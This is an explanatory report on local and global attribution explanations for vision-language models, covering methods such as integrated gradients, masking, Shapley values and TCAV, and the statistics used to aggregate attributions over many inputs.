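# Global and local explanations of vision-language models: aggregating attributions over many inputs

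## What local and global explanations of a vision-language model are

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that takes an image and text and outputs a matching score, an answer or new text. People use such models to search photo collections by description, read scanned forms and ask questions about pictures. A model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why it gave a particular answer. Researchers therefore compute explanations, often in the form of attributions. An attribution gives each part of one input (a patch of the image, a word of the question) a score for how much it contributed to one output. Researchers usually show the scores for an image as colours drawn over it, which is called a heatmap.

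Suppose a vision-language model receives a photograph of a street with the question "What colour is the bus?" and answers "red", and its attribution heatmap is brightest on the bus. The heatmap is a local explanation because it covers a single output for a single input. The claim that the model answers colour questions from the named object is a global explanation, because it describes behaviour over a population of inputs, here every colour question that anyone might ask. One heatmap cannot establish that claim, so researchers often compute attributions for many inputs and combine them into one statistic, called an aggregate attribution. How well this statistic supports the claim depends partly on what each attribution measured, which varies across models and methods.

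### Three kinds of model

A dual encoder processes the image and the text separately and then compares the results. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs. One network turns the image into a vector, and another turns the text into a vector of the same length. The match score is the cosine similarity of the two, which CLIP computes as a dot product after scaling both vectors to length one (*Generative Models*, 2026). An attribution for CLIP explains this match score. CLIP cannot answer the bus question directly, but a user can compare its scores for "a red bus" and "a blue bus". A heatmap for the "red bus" score alone may highlight the bus because of the word "bus" rather than its colour. Attributing the difference between the two scores would come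 closer to explaining the answer about colour.

An answer classifier combines image and text inside the network and then picks from a fixed list of answers. LXMERT, a model from 2019, can work this way. *Interpretable Neural Computation for Real-World Compositional Visual Question Answering* (2020) describes LXMERT's three encoders: one for the image (given as a sequence of detected objects), one for the words, and one that relates the two. For an answer classifier, the attribution explains the probability of one answer on the list, such as "red".

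A text generator writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. LLaVA and GPT-4o are of this kind. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the usual attribution explains the probability of one next token, or its logit, the raw score from which the model computes the probability. If the answer is "The bus is red", the analyst has to choose a token, and a map for "The" will say little about colour. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, instead explain the likelihood of the whole answer A given the image I and text T:

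$$P(A \mid I, T) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid I, T, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

They also argue that methods built for models such as CLIP and LXMERT transfer poorly to text generators with billions of parameters. Much of the older literature concerns dual encoders and answer classifiers, so its methods may not work well on these generators.

### Gradients and the choice of baseline

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes slightly. The simplest heatmaps show the gradient for each pixel, but they can miss inputs that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output is 1 only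 because x moved from 0 to 2. Similarly, if a model already assigns a probability near 1 to the bus being red, small changes to the bus pixels may make no difference to the output, and the heatmap would then give those pixels no credit.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from an uninformative input, the baseline, to the real one. For input x, baseline x′ and output F, the score of feature i is

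$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy example the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by x − x′ = 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the full change in output. In general the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice a sum over steps approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues report needing 20 to 300 gradient calls. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies the method to the next-token logit of text generators and uses only 8 steps. With so few steps, the scores may miss the exact total by a noticeable margin.

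Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for vision and an all-zero embedding (the vector that stands for a token) for text. A vision-language model needs a baseline for both at once. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* pairs a black image with padding tokens in place of the user's words and leaves the surrounding template unchanged. In *DocXEval*, a study of models that read scanned documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) test combinations of baselines across text, layout and image. They replace between 10% and 80% of the features at random and measure how the model performs on the damaged inputs. They want a replacement that removes information without producing an input unlike the training data.

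The choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose the bus is black and the baseline is a black image. For every black pixel on the bus, x − x′ is zero, so its integrated gradient is zero too, however much the answer "black" depends on that pixel. A careful reader might spot the problem in one heatmap, but an average over thousands of colour questions would make it look as if dark objects had no effect on the model's answers.

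### Attention weights

Most current vision-language models are transformers, networks in which each token (a piece of text or an image patch) gathers information from other tokens in proportion to attention weights. Attention-based methods treat a high weight as a sign that a token is important. They take little extra computation, since the model computes the weights anyway.

Attention weights are weak evidence of what drove a prediction. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers could sometimes alter the weights without much effect on the prediction. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) adds that attention weights leave out the value matrices, which determine what information moves between tokens, and the network's other layers. Several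 later methods multiply each attention weight by its gradient and keep only the positive products, so that a weight counts only where increasing it would raise the output.

### Masking

A masking method hides part of the input, runs the model again and records how the output changes. Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 on the full photograph, 0.5 with the bus covered by a grey box and 0.8 with the surrounding street covered instead. The bus then scores 0.4 and the street 0.1. Occlusion slides the mask across the input. LIME masks many random combinations of parts and fits a linear model to the results.

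The shape of the mask affects the explanation. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) compares three shapes. A mask that follows an object's outline leaves a silhouette from which the model may still recognise the object. A rectangular box hides the silhouette but also covers parts of neighbouring objects, so Goldshmidt proposes a box that spares the neighbours. On GPT-4o, the top-scoring object was the expected one 60.6% of the time with this modified box, 57.6% with the outline and 53.2% with the plain box. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more general concern that a masked image can look unnatural, and the score may fall simply because the network never saw anything like it in training.

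Even so, masking did well in the broadest comparison here. Saifullah and colleagues tested 13 methods on four models and eight document datasets, and judged occlusion, a masking method, the most faithful and interpretable overall. An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used.

### Shapley values

Scores from masking one part at a time may not add up to the parts' combined effect. In the bus example, if "red" has a probability of 0.2 with both the bus and the street hidden, revealing both raises it by 0.7, but the two masking scores add up to only 0.5. The bus and the street partly substitute for each other (a London street already suggests a red bus), so masking only one of them misses the evidence they share.

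A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages over every order in which the parts could be added. Starting from nothing, adding the bus first raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, a gain of 0.6; adding it after the street raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. The bus gets the average, 0.5. The same sum gives the street 0.2, and now the total is 0.7. For a set N of features, and v(S) the output when only the features in S are present, the formula is

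$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to single predictions, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They prove that, among methods that write an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions. The scores must add up to the output, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context.

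The theorem does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models cannot accept an image with parts missing, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features that are present. Estimating that expectation usually means replacing the absent features with values from other data, as if the features were independent.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation Shapley values require. Zhu and colleagues divide an image into 12 × 12 patches, which gives 2^144 subsets, or about 2 × 10^43. They train a small two-layer network to imitate the large model's answer likelihood on masked versions of one image, then estimate the Shapley values by sampling from the small network. Saifullah and colleagues used inputs with hundreds or thousands of features and found that KernelSHAP, a standard sampling estimate, did considerably worse than occlusion on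 every criterion except completeness.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller value all along the path from baseline to input, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two results somewhat subjective. Proofs have not settled the matter either. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and the paper's four replacement claims each rest on a different set of axioms.

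### Open and closed models

Many commercial models are closed, meaning outsiders can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect weights, gradients or attention. This rules out half of the methods above for these models.

| Family | What the analyst needs | Closed model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-based | Weights and a backward pass | No |
| Attention-based | Attention weights from inside the network | No |
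| Masking-based | Repeated runs on edited inputs | Yes |
| Shapley values by masking | The same, with many more runs | Yes |

The methods marked "yes" differ in which model outputs they need. The method of Zhu and colleagues needs no gradients, but it does need output probabilities, which a closed service may not provide. PixelSHAP, Goldshmidt's method, needs only the text of the answers. It finds the objects in an image with a segmentation model, masks them in various combinations, sends each edited image to the vision-language model with the same question, and measures how similar each new answer is to the original. This similarity, the cosine between the embeddings of the two answers, is used as v(S) in the Shapley formula.

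Goldshmidt ran PixelSHAP on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at about 53 and 28 seconds per image. The top-scoring object was the expected one for 60.6% and 67.5% of images, against 37.5% for the rule "pick the most central object". The expected object was the one GPT-4o named as necessary when it wrote the questions, so the figures measure agreement with a sensible expectation. If a model answered from something else and PixelSHAP correctly showed this, the result would still count as an error. PixelSHAP also explains a different output, which is how much the wording of the answer changes. A text embedding may well place "The bus is red" close to "The bus is blue", which could hide the change that matters in colour questions.

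### What population the claim covers

In *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer*, Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek (2023) define three levels of explanation for models that estimate the chance that a shot becomes a goal. The definitions carry over well to vision-language models. For a model f, a local explanation takes f and one observation x, a global explanation takes f and the whole dataset D of n observations, and a "glocal" or semi-global explanation takes f and a group M of m observations, with m < n. In soccer, these levels correspond to one shot, all shots, and the shots of one player or team. Cavus and colleagues argue that the glocal level is often the useful one, because a coach wants to know about a player.

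For the bus model, the local explanation covers this photograph with this question. A claim about every question in a test set is global. "This model answers colour questions from the named object" is semi-global, since colour questions are one type among many. These levels depend on the population being studied. An analyst who studies only colour questions could call the same claim global, and would then call a claim about buses semi-global. A claim therefore needs to specify its population. No set of heatmaps could confirm or refute "This model relies on objects", because it doesn't specify which inputs it covers.

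A dataset-wide average can also hide differences between groups. Saifullah and colleagues averaged occlusion scores for LayoutLMv3, a model that combines a document's text, layout and page image. In one classification dataset, the text mattered relatively more for government tenders, while the image dominated for financial reports.

### Three things that go by the name "global"

Authors use "global" and "holistic" for different things. Some mean one map for a whole generated answer. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) merges the maps of an answer's individual tokens into one and presents this as global explainability. The merged map covers more of the output but only one image and one prompt, so it is local in this report's terms.

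Other papers use "global explanation" to mean a summary over many inputs. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) finds several local explanations for each image an image classifier labels, translates them into named object parts, and searches for a short set of part-based rules that covers the classifier's predictions on the entire dataset. The translation is needed because the same pixel position can show different things in different images. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) blacks out whatever a vision model's heatmap marks as unimportant and has a vision-language model score how well the visible remainder fits the predicted label. It then counts images in a two-by-two table by whether the prediction is right and whether the visible evidence is adequate. This separates right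 answers on poor evidence from other right answers, which an accuracy figure would count together. However, errors in the vision-language model's scores carry over into the table. Those scores had a correlation with human scores of between 0.50 and 0.64, depending on model and settings, compared with 0.71 between the human annotators.

A third usage covers methods that start from a concept and measure its influence over a whole class, with no heatmaps to combine. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, is the standard example. To ask whether stripes matter to an image classifier's "zebra" output, the analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and records the activations that both sets produce in one layer l of the network. A linear classifier then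 learns to separate the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, v, stands for "striped". For each zebra image x, the method computes how fast the zebra logit h rises as the activations f(x) move in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard any concept whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

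TCAV still counts over inputs, but its unit is a concept direction, whereas an average of heatmaps uses pixels. "Striped" is the same direction for every image, while the pixel at row 40, column 60 can be a stripe in one photograph and grass in the next. For the bus model, an analyst could supply one set of pictures of red surfaces and another of London streets, then compare how often each direction raises the logit of "red". The analyst has to think of the concepts first, so TCAV misses a shortcut that nobody thought to collect pictures of, such as a photographer's watermark. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar complaint about gathering a complete set of concepts for a large collection.

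### Uses, and the cost of reading maps by hand

A local explanation is useful when someone disputes a single answer. If a model rejects a photograph submitted with an insurance claim, the claimant needs to know what in that photograph led to the rejection, which an average over ten thousand others does not show. A global explanation is useful for auditing a model, comparing two models, or finding shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right output in the data at hand but not in general.

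In one such search, Saifullah and colleagues listed the words with the highest attributions for LayoutLMv3 on a collection of scanned documents from the tobacco industry. "Tobacco" and "Cigarette" appeared across several document classes to which they seem irrelevant. A high score for "Tobacco" in a single letter from a cigarette company would be unsurprising, but its recurrence across unrelated classes looks suspicious. This suggests a problem but doesn't establish one, because common words have more chances to enter such a list, and stop words like "the" dominated this one.

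An auditor who looks through some heatmaps instead of computing statistics may miss an uncommon behaviour. Suppose the bus model answers 5% of colour questions from the background. The probability that 20 randomly chosen heatmaps all fail to show this is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To bring that below 5%, the auditor needs 59 heatmaps, or 299 if the behaviour occurs in 1% of inputs. Even then, the auditor may see the behaviour only once, which is not enough to estimate how common it is.

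They also assume that the auditor recognises the behaviour on sight, but there is evidence against this. Kim and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with captions written into them, then tested the classifiers on pictures without captions to establish roughly whether each relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people saw sets of four images with their heatmaps and rated how much the picture and the caption each mattered to the model. They ranked the two correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The study is old and covers only two kinds of gradient map on image classifiers, so the 52% figure should not be applied to current text generators. But the participants had an easier task than the auditor, because they had only two cues to consider and both were named in advance.

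## Choosing the claim, the inputs and the summary statistic

Most aggregate attributions, the alternative to reading heatmaps by hand, are averages, and one formula covers them:

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[\,g(\varphi(x))\,\big]$$

Here x is one input (an image with its text), and μ is the population of inputs, including how much weight each kind of input gets. The attribution φ(x) is a list of scores for the parts of x, and g turns that list into the number to average. Nobody can run a model on every possible input, so the analyst draws n of them and averages over those:

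$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(\varphi(x_i))$$

This matches common usage. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) describes global methods as showing how a model behaves on average for a given dataset. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024) uses a simple version of the formula, in which a region's global importance is the mean of its local importances over n inputs.

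A claim is incomplete unless it states the population, the attribution and the summary, which are three separate choices. "The model relies on the bus more than the street" omits all three. A complete version might be "Over the colour questions in this test set, each counted once, the named object has a higher mean absolute Shapley value than any other region, computed for the logit of the model's answer with hidden regions painted grey." If the claim did not name the attribution, a second analyst could use integrated gradients with a black baseline, which assigns no attribution to black buses, and reach the opposite conclusion from the same photographs.

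Even with a fixed dataset, the analyst can change the population by weighting the inputs. Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura (2019), in *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions*, explain a prediction on tabular data by averaging the attributions of the ten training examples that influenced it most, each weighted by its influence. They then measure recall, the share of the features in a small decision tree that this average recovers. For a neural network on the Titanic passenger data, recall was 70% with integrated gradients on the test point alone and 95% with the weighted average. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on the Iris flower data, however, the weighted average reduced recall with SHAP from 95% to 85%. Because the decision tree is a different model from the one under study, higher recall means closer agreement with the tree, but not necessarily a more faithful explanation.

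Averaging works only if each entry of φ(x) refers to the same thing in every input, and pixel positions do not meet this condition. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) points out that averaging by pixel would obscure a watermark that moves between photographs. The examples below therefore use named regions such as "the street".

### Means of signed and absolute scores

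Suppose an analyst scores three regions for the logit of "red" in 1,000 photographs of buses. The street scores +0.4 in half of them, where it looks like London, and −0.4 in the other half, where it suggests another colour. A picture agency's watermark scores 0.9 in the 10% of photographs that carry it and zero elsewhere. The sky always scores 0.1. Four common summaries give these results:

| Region | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Mean rank (by absolute score) | Ranked first |
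| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street | 0 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 90% |
| Watermark | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2.8 | 10% |
| Sky | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0% |

Each region comes last in at least one column. The street comes last by signed mean because its positive and negative scores cancel, although it has the largest effect in 90% of the photographs.

Signed means are still useful when the direction of an effect matters. If the scores for each input add up to the change in output from the baseline, as Shapley values do, then the signed means add up to the average change. In their soccer study, Cavus and colleagues added up signed SHAP values over all of a team's shots in a season. For Napoli, the distance and angle of the shots lowered the estimated chance of scoring in 2021/22, when the team came third, and raised it in 2022/23, when it won the league. Absolute values would have hidden this change of sign. *Aggregated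 Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* also mentions the option of averaging the positive and negative scores separately. The street would then have means of +0.2 and −0.2, which reveal the disagreement and still add up to the signed mean.

Taking absolute values before averaging prevents cancellation. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, do this because they want to know whether a word or image patch is active, whichever way it pushes the output. However, errors in the attributions then stop cancelling too. Consider a region that has no effect, but whose estimated scores scatter around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its signed mean approaches zero as the sample grows, while its mean absolute value approaches 0.08. In the table above, that would put a region the model ignores just below the watermark. (Whether a low mean absolute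 Shapley value proves that a feature is unimportant is a separate problem.)

The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) average the scores of all pixels in a named segment, such as a dog's eyes, and then take the absolute value of that average. Positive and negative scores within a segment therefore cancel, which they intend because it ranks segments with consistent evidence above segments with mixed, noisy signs. Taking the absolute value of each pixel's score first could produce a different ranking from the same heatmaps.

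Some inputs also produce much larger scores than others, and these can dominate an average. Suppose the image's scores total 9 and the text's total 1 for one question, while for another they total 0.1 and 0.9. The image's share is 90% for the first question and 10% for the second, which average to 50%. If the analyst adds up the raw scores before dividing, the image gets 9.1 out of 11, or 83%. The average share counts both questions equally, while the pooled figure mostly reflects the first. Either may be reasonable, but the analyst has to state which one the claim uses.

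Even a well-defined mean is hard to interpret without a comparison. Hinns and Martens point out that a score of 15 for a segment has no meaning on its own, since it depends on the attribution method, dataset and model. It becomes informative when compared with the score of another segment, or of the same segment in another model.

### Rare cues

The watermark has the largest effect of the three regions wherever it appears, but its mean of 0.09 is lower than the sky's 0.1. An auditor who checked the regions in order of their means would check it last. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) explains that a single importance figure combines the magnitude of an effect with its prevalence, and reports that features with low global importance can be extremely important for specific individuals. To address this, it proposes a plot that shows magnitude, prevalence and direction together.

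The share of inputs a feature affects and its average effect on those inputs can give much of the same information. The watermark affects 10% of photographs by 0.9 on average, and the sky affects all of them by 0.1. If the analyst needs a single number, one that gives large scores more weight will rank the watermark higher. The root mean square, for instance, is 0.28 for the watermark and 0.1 for the sky. But it is also more sensitive than the mean to a few extreme scores caused by attribution errors.

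Another option is to average only over the inputs that contain the cue. Hinns and Martens call this relative aggregation. Their "absolute" aggregation, which has nothing to do with sign, counts a missing segment as zero. The watermark scores 0.9 by the relative method and 0.09 by the absolute one. When they added watermarks to photographs of zebras, relative aggregation gave the watermark 0.0135 and the mane 0.0051.

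Relative averages have the opposite weakness. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) shows this for text classifiers using anchors, words that keep a prediction the same, with high probability, when other words in the document change at random. If "the" is an anchor in 200 of its 10,000 occurrences, "Christmas" in 40 of 50, and "zeppelin" in its only occurrence, counting anchors puts "the" first, because even a small rate of falsely identified anchors adds up over 10,000 occurrences. Dividing by the number of occurrences puts "zeppelin" first, with 100% based on a single document. Accumulated errors on frequent words may explain why stop words dominated Saifullah and colleagues' list for scanned documents.

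Mor and colleagues correct for frequency by comparing two shares. For a word w, let a(w) be its share of all anchor occurrences in a class and b(w) its share of all other occurrences. If a marked anchor is genuine with probability α, they estimate the word's share of genuine anchors as

$$\tilde{q}(w) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,a(w) - \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)\,b(w)$$

A common word that becomes an anchor only by accident has similar values of a and b, so the subtraction removes much of its advantage. In a test on a spam classifier for toy and game reviews, deleting the words this method ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than deleting those ranked highest by a plain sum or average. A simpler safeguard is to print the number of occurrences beside each relative average, as Hinns and Martens do in their diagrams.

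### Ranks

Ranking the regions within each input before averaging solves the problem of scale, because an input with large scores then counts no more than one with small scores. Hinns and Martens use mean ranks partly for this reason. For 100 photographs of chihuahuas and a standard image classifier, the eyes had the best mean rank, followed by other parts of the face. Because they ranked the same list of segments in every photograph, they could also test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. They found no significant difference between the ears and the head.

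However, ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores. A region that scores 0.9 when the next one scores 0.05 gets the same rank as a region that scores 0.41 when the next one scores 0.40. Mean rank is even worse than the mean score at finding the watermark. The watermark ranks third in 90% of the photographs and first in the rest, so its mean rank is still 2.8.

Hinns and Martens rank a segment last when the segmentation model does not find it, so segments that are easy to detect tend to rank higher. They compared six attribution methods on the chihuahuas and found much agreement, but they warn that this could be misleading. All six methods used the same segmentation, so they all ranked the same undetected segments last.

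The share of inputs where a region ranks first is easier to interpret, and it reveals the watermark, which ranks first on 10% of inputs. It misses regions that always contribute but never rank first, such as the sky, which scores 0%. That may be acceptable for finding shortcuts, since a cue that determines even a few answers is usually more worrying than one that slightly shifts all of them.

### Direction, uncertainty, fidelity and stability

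A ranking by mean absolute score does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds this direction to SHAP rankings for regression models on tabular data. It selects the k features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values, then fits a linear regression that predicts the model's own output from those features. The sign of each coefficient gives the direction, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain the coefficient is. The method also reports fidelity, the share of the variation in the model's output that the regression reproduces, and stability, which measures how little the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the inputs and refits the regression.

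They prove that importance and direction can come apart, using the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = a\big(x_1^2 - \mathbb{E}[x_1^2]\big) + c\,x_2$$

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and x₁ is symmetric around zero. A large a makes x₁ the more important feature by mean absolute SHAP value. Its coefficient in the regression is nevertheless zero, because high and low values of x₁ raise the output equally.

In 100 runs on synthetic data, about 56% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction, while the method always recovered the signs of the truly linear ones. The results on real data show why fidelity and stability need separate figures:

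| Dataset | Fidelity | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined Cycle Power Plant | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Airfoil Self-Noise | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Bike Sharing | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| California Housing | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The regression for California Housing fits its model better than the one for Airfoil Self-Noise, but its coefficients vary much more with the sample of inputs. The coefficients for Bike Sharing are fairly stable, but the regression misses most of the model's behaviour. The confidence intervals treat the selected features as given, so they leave out the uncertainty in the selection.

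The φ-Table would need some adaptation for vision-language models. Its coefficient describes what happens when a feature such as temperature or floor area goes up or down. A region such as "the street" has no numerical value that can rise or fall, so the analyst would first have to describe each photograph with numbers, such as the size of the bus or the brightness of the street. Separating importance from direction carries over more easily. Reporting that the street has a mean absolute score of 0.4 and a positive score in 50% of photographs would prevent the most obvious misreading.

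### Groups of similar attributions

When a model behaves in two different ways, an average attribution may describe neither. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) introduced Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), which sorts attributions into groups instead. GAM first converts the absolute scores for each input into percentages of their total. It then measures how differently each pair of attributions ranks the features, giving more weight to features that score highly in both. Finally, the K-medoids clustering algorithm chooses K of the attributions as representatives and assigns every other attribution to the nearest one. The output is these K attributions and the number of inputs each represents.

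Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on 2,000 synthetic inputs, using LIME for the attributions. Feature A alone determined the right class for half of the inputs, and feature B alone for the other half. GAM found a group of 953 inputs whose typical attribution gave A 93% of the importance, and a group of 1,047 whose typical attribution gave B 95%. Averaging these two attributions, weighted by group size, gives A 47% and B 53%, which suggests a model that weighs both features about equally on every input. In a second dataset, A determined the class for 75% of inputs, and GAM put 72% of them in A's group.

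The grouping depends heavily on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, the groups for the synthetic data contained 610 and 1,390 inputs, so A's group had 31% of the total, which fits neither dataset. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the group sizes varied greatly with the baseline, and that the data had no natural baseline.

GAM would also have trouble with the bus photographs, because it drops the sign and so would group the streets that count towards "red" with the streets that count against it. One of its two distance measures, based on Kendall's tau, adds a penalty for each pair of features that two attributions rank in opposite order. The penalty is the product of both features' scores in both attributions. The watermark scores zero in photographs without one, so every penalty that involves it is zero, and so is the distance between photographs with and without the watermark.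 Real attributions are rarely exactly zero, but the penalties would still be small. GAM's other measure, based on Spearman's rho, does separate the photographs, because the watermark pushes the street from first place to second and the sky from second to third.

GAM also assumes that each feature has the same meaning in every input, and Ibrahim and colleagues contrast their setting with image recognition. An analyst of a vision-language model would have to label the image regions before grouping their attributions.

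### A chosen set of examples

The analyst can also skip the summary figure and show people a few well-chosen explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, propose a method for this called submodular pick. It gives each feature j an importance based on its scores over all inputs, and then looks for a set V of at most B inputs that together display as much importance as possible:

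$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\varphi_j(x_i)|}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } x \in V \text{ has } \varphi_j(x) \neq 0\big]\; I_j$$

The coverage c(V) counts each feature once, so a second input with the same features adds nothing. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so Ribeiro and colleagues add one input at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage.

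For the 1,000 bus photographs, the importances are 20 for the street, 10 for the sky and 9.5 for the watermark. A photograph without the watermark covers a total importance of 30, and one with it covers 39.5, so submodular pick chooses a photograph with the watermark first. It therefore immediately finds a cue that is hard to see in the mean. But as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a viewer cannot tell from the chosen photographs whether the watermark appears in 10% of the collection or 90%. Submodular pick is useful for discovering a cue, but the analyst then needs to know how often the cue appears to say how much it matters.

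Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such examples help people judge a model. They trained one text classifier on raw newsgroup posts about religion, and another after removing words that would not generalise, such as those from message headers. The first did better on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on religious and atheist websites (57.3% against 69.0%). People in groups of 100 looked at explanations for six documents and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. They chose correctly more often when submodular pick selected the documents than when the documents were random. Ribeiro and colleagues left the importance I undefined for images, because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next.

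### When the mix of inputs reverses a comparison

A comparison between models can go wrong even with a sensible attribution and summary, if the models are scored on different mixtures of inputs. Take the image share, meaning the percentage of total absolute attribution that falls on the image, for two invented models:

| | Colour questions | Yes/no questions | Colour questions among correct answers | Average over correct answers |
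| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 20% | 36% |
| Model B | 55% | 25% | 80% | 49% |

Model A has the higher image share on both types of question. But if the analyst scores each model only on the questions it answers correctly, A's average is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36%, while B's is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 25 = 49%. B's average is higher only because most of its correct answers are to colour questions, where both models have higher image shares. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses in the total.

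Scoring every question, whether the model answers it rightly or wrongly, removes the problem as long as both models get the same test set. Parcalabescu and Frank argue for this for a different reason. Earlier measures defined the importance of the image as the drop in accuracy when the image is missing. If a model uses the image but misinterprets it, and its answer is wrong both with and without the image, accuracy does not drop and the image appears not to matter. A Shapley value measures the image's contribution to the output whether or not the output is correct, so it can still show that the model used the image.

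Sometimes the claim is about correct answers, for example when an auditor asks whether a model is right for the right reasons. The analyst can then average within each question type and combine the averages with the same weights for both models. With equal weights, A has 45% and B has 40%, which agrees with the results for each type. The analyst can also use only the questions that both models answer correctly. This also gives both models the same mix of question types, but these may be mostly easy questions, and the claim would then cover only those.

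### Sampling error and repeated images

An average over a sample differs from the population average by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference and, for n independent inputs, equals the standard deviation between inputs divided by √n. If the image share has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, 1,500 inputs give a standard error of 12/√1500 = 0.31 points, and 100 inputs give 1.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so it would be ±0.6 points with 1,500 inputs and ±2.4 points with 100. Parcalabescu and Frank used 1,500 samples from the COCO collection of captioned photographs in one of their tests. PixelSHAP needed 53 seconds per image for GPT-4o, and at that speed 1,500 images would take about 22 hours.

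These figures assume independent inputs, but datasets often contain several questions about the same image. If a photograph is dark and blurry, a model may rely on the text for every question about it, so the second and third questions add less information than the first. With m questions per image and a correlation of ρ between scores for the same image, the variance of the average increases by a factor that *GYROval* (2026) attributes to the statistician Leslie Kish and calls the design effect:

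$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The factor ranges from 1 at ρ = 0, where the standard error is unchanged, to m at ρ = 1, where all the questions about an image count as one. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.5 the factor is 2, so 1,500 questions about 500 images give only as much information as 750 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.31 to 0.44 points. Even an unlimited number of questions about the same 500 images would only reduce it to 0.38, while adding another 500 images with three questions each would bring it back to 0.31.

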